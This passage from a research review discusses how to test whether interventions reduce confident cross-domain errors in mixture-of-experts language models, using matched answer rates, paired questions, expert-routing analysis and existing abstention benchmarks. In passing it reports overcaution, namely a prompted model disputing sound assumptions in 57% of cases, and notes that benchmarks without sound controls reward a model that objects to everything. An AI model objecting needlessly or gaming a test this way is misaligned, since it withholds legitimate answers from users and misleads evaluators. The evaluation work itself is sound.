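Developers could apply Arora and colleagues' reward to an MoE model without changes, because the reward depends only on the final outcome. It needs no labels showing when to decline, which removes one of the obstacles to a meta-expert. But the model learns caution only from mistakes it makes in training that a program can check. To learn caution about trawl nets, it would need training questions about them that it mistakes for computer networking questions, and a way to mark its fluent answers wrong.

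## How could one test whether an intervention reduces confident cross-domain errors?

A sound test would have every system answer the same share of questions, then count each system's confident wrong answers to border cases. No existing dataset is ready for this, though several could be adapted. A system could meet Mars's criteria for success without making fewer of these errors, because those criteria measure other things.

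### Mars's criteria

Mars sets a separate criterion for each proposal, apart from a prediction that the answer rate will fall as abstention rises, which is true by definition.

| Criterion | How a system could pass and keep every confident error |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between experts tracks human labels of border cases | The experts disagree on border cases the model gets right and agree on those it gets wrong |
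| On labelled border cases, the answers given are right more often than with one expert | The system declines only the questions on which it was hesitant and wrong |
| An expert's output entropy rises with distance from its domain | Border cases lie close to the wrong expert's domain, so its entropy stays low on them |
| A meta-expert beats a confidence threshold at finding border cases | It flags hesitant errors and border cases the model gets right |

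Suppose a model gives confident wrong answers to 50 of 100 border questions, and its experts disagree on the other 50 and on 10 of 100 ordinary questions. Disagreement then has a correlation of 0.44 with the human labels that mark questions as border or ordinary, even though it never coincides with any of those errors.

The second criterion comes closest to a proper test because it requires border questions with known answers. But accuracy can rise without any drop in confident errors. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, 50 confidently wrong and 20 hesitantly wrong, declining the 20 hesitant ones raises its accuracy on the questions it answers from 30% to 37.5% but leaves all 50 confident errors. The fourth criterion is easy to meet because a confidence threshold cannot catch errors made with confidence above it.

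Mars points out that operators can monitor disagreement and entropy in a live system without knowing the right answers. Such monitoring could reveal a change in the questions users ask, but not whether the system makes fewer errors. Mars also suggests comparing live versions of a system on user engagement, error rates and task success. Engagement would be a poor guide because, according to Mars, people who don't know both domains cannot reliably spot these errors.

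### Why the answer rate has to match

Suppose a model answers 900 ordinary questions and 100 border questions, all with 95% confidence. It gets 720 of the ordinary questions and 50 of the border questions right, so its ECE is 0.18. An intervention that lowers its confidence on the ordinary questions to 80%, which matches its accuracy there, reduces the ECE to 0.045 but leaves all 50 confident errors on border questions.

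Another intervention declines 30% of questions at random. Confident errors on border questions drop to 35 on average, and so do right answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects to comparing raw hallucination rates because random withholding lowers them "without improving a single decision". *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline because the error rate among the remaining answers stays the same however many the system declines.

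| System | Border questions answered | Confident errors | Right answers | Errors as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Less confident on ordinary questions | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Declines 30% at random | 70 | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| Declines 25 errors and 5 right answers | 70 | 25 | 45 | 36% |

Only the last system has learned anything about its errors, and the fair comparison is between its 25 errors and the 35 that remain after random declining. A tester can make such comparisons by moving each system's confidence threshold until all the systems answer the same share of questions. If $t_a$ is the threshold at which a system answers a share $a$ of the whole test, the measure is

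$$E(a) = \frac{1}{n_{\text{border}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{border}} \mathbf{1}[\text{confidence}_i \ge t_a]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i \text{ is wrong}]$$

An error counts as confident here if it is among the system's surest answers. An intervention that lowers all confidence scores by the same rule gains nothing, because the threshold falls too. Reporting $E(a)$ at several answer rates would prevent a developer from reporting only a favourable one.

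A detector that declines border questions should be compared with random declining at the same answer rate, measured across ordinary and border questions together. Suppose a test has 100 of each, and the model gets all the ordinary questions and half the border questions right. A detector that declines 40 border questions, without knowing which of them the model would get wrong, leaves 30 errors and 130 right answers. Random declining at the same 80% answer rate leaves 40 errors and 120 right answers, so the detector does better by recognising border questions. If the tester matched the rates on border questions alone, random declining would also leave 30 errors, and the comparison would not show this benefit.

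### Questions in pairs

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar error within medicine. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair changes only the symptoms that distinguish two similar diseases, which changes the correct diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of those.

The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnosed the first patient in a pair correctly wrongly gives the second patient the same diagnosis. The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models clearly miss decisive details, but the task may be harder than it looks. The researchers chose patients for whom the source data gave the two diseases almost equal probability, and GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the first diagnoses right. The researchers also did not measure confidence.

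A test for TEE could use the same design across two domains, with a third version of each question to check what the model knows:

| Version | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Border | "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?", after a conversation about trawling | Shows whether the model applies the wrong domain |
| Twin | The same question, after a conversation about an office's computers | Shows whether the model can answer it in the familiar domain |
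| Plain | "What happens to a trawl that fills too quickly?" | Shows whether the model knows the answer when the wording doesn't mislead |

The twin also exposes systems that object to everything. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that a prompt telling a model to check a question's assumptions made it dispute sound and false assumptions alike, with 57% false challenges. Controls also help to interpret the opposite failure. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it was not generally cautious.

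The tester should also ask the model separately which subject the question is about. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* that models often answer a flawed science question as if it were sound, but label it flawed when asked to judge it. If a model identifies the net as a trawl but still writes about throughput, it has the information it needs and fails to use it.

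### Telling a wrong expert from a missing one

For open MoE models, a tester can record which experts run on the shared words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences use the same word, either in one sense or in two. They corrected the overlap for chance:

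$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{shared} - \text{expected}}{k - \text{expected}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. After correcting for chance, sharing five experts gives an overlap of 0.61. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was lower when a word was used in different senses than when it was used in the same sense, especially in the middle layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak found a more extreme example in their very small model, where "bank" activated mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank".

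Routers therefore do respond to a word's sense when the context makes it clear. TEE predicts that this response fails on the questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, the routes for "net" in its trawling and networking senses should overlap more than they do on questions the model gets right.

The tester cannot tell from a record of routes whether different experts would have helped, so the tester also has to force other routes. Choosing the best of many routes after seeing the answer would exaggerate the benefit, as it did in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. To avoid this, the tester notes which experts run most on the plain version of the question, raises their routing scores on the border question and lets the model answer again.

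| Plain version | Border question with the plain version's experts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong experts: a routing-induced error |
| Right | Still wrong | A misreading outside the router, or too weak a change of route |
| Wrong | Still wrong | Missing knowledge: a coverage-induced error |

Any disturbance will change some answers, so the tester should repeat the procedure with experts from an unrelated question and count only the corrections beyond those this second run produces. A model such as FlexOlmo would allow a cleaner check of errors caused by missing coverage, because the tester could leave out the expert for one subject and know it was missing.

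### What to compare the intervention with

The test should include a dense model for comparison, preferably one trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. In Chen and colleagues' results on MedEinst, the bias trap rate was 43.3% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, and 43.5% for the dense Qwen3-32B, and both got about 40% of the first diagnoses right. These results give no sign that a router makes the error more common, but they cover only one pair of models, which differ in size as well as design.

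The intervention should also beat ordinary temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation, fitted on a mixture that includes border questions. On questions with two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change which questions the model is more confident about, so at a matched answer rate it performs exactly as well as the original model. If an intervention doubles the computation, a fair comparison is the original model answering each question twice and abstaining when its answers conflict.

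Developers who train on border cases need to test on types of border cases they did not train on, because performance can drop. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that detectors that read a model's internal representations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the dataset used to develop them, but only 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit. Vocabulary probably explains much of the difference, since a classifier given only the words in each question scored 0.87 on the first dataset and 0.59 when trained and tested on CREPE.

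Pairing the questions does not fully solve this problem, because a conversation about trawling still has to use fishing terms. If fishing supplied only cross-domain questions, a detector could learn to flag any conversation that contains those terms. Each domain should therefore supply the cross-domain question in some pairs and the familiar question in others.

Selecting test questions because the original model got them wrong would also distort the result. It would make every alternative look better than it is, and even the original model would probably do better on a second run if its answers varied. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real improvement from chance. With 100 border questions and a true error rate of 50%, chance alone can produce anywhere from about 40 to 60 errors.

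### Datasets that could serve

Most available datasets contain flawed questions. FaultyScience (Ahn and colleagues) contains science questions with hidden flaws, and BullshitBench, from the model-ranking organisation Arena, consists of nonsense written in real technical terms. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead combines neighbouring scientific fields within one conversation.

| Dataset | Size | Contents | Results |
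|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, as used in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* | 1,000 questions, half of them sound | Reddit questions, with and without false assumptions | Answer confidence detects false assumptions with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58 |
| FaultyScience | 15,808 questions, of which 1,000 form the test set | Flawed questions from eight disciplines | Four models noticed 10% to 35% of flaws unprompted, and 75% to 95% when asked to judge the question |
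| BullshitBench v2 | 100 questions | Nonsense about software, finance, law, medicine and physics | Models clearly objected to between 2% and 91% |
| PhantomBench | 62,411 concepts | Invented terms, events, places and works | Six models treated between 7% and 73% as real |
| XDomainBench | 8,598 conversations | Up to four of 20 fields combined | Average success of six large models fell from 38.7% with one field to 27.1% with four |

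CREPE is the most useful of the false-premise sets because its false-premise and sound questions come from the same source, and the models' confidence barely differed between them. FalseQA also has sound controls. The version that *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses has 687 questions of each kind, though that paper cautions against treating it as a clean benchmark. FaultyScience's test set and BullshitBench contain no sound questions, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

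BullshitBench suggests that having a router matters less than how developers train the model. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are both MoE models, but Qwen clearly objected to 78% of the questions and DeepSeek to 13%.

*PhantomBench* is suited to testing for coverage-induced errors, and it includes a comparison closely related to Mars's claim about specialists. Two language models fine-tuned on medicine and law treated more invented terms from their own fields as real than the general model they came from (76% against 67%, and 90% against 64%). But another medical model treated far fewer as real than its general counterpart did (47% against 90%). The models that declined the most invented terms also tended to decline more real ones, so these comparisons should also be made at matched answer rates.

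XDomainBench is the only one of the five built around neighbouring domains, but it tests whether a model can combine them, not whether it mistakes one for another. Its scores are also hard to trust, because Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, succeeded in 74.6% of single-field conversations with definite answers, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in 42.5%.

None of the five contains true border cases. Developers would have to write these, but they could find suitable words automatically. *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) describes a method for detecting words whose meaning varies between research fields. "Bias", for example, means different things in statistics, optoelectronics, cognitive psychology and climatology. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to make a clear question ambiguous with the smallest possible change, such as dropping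 a date or place. To write border cases, developers would do the reverse and add just enough context to an ambiguous question to settle its meaning. Someone who knows both fields would then have to check the answers.
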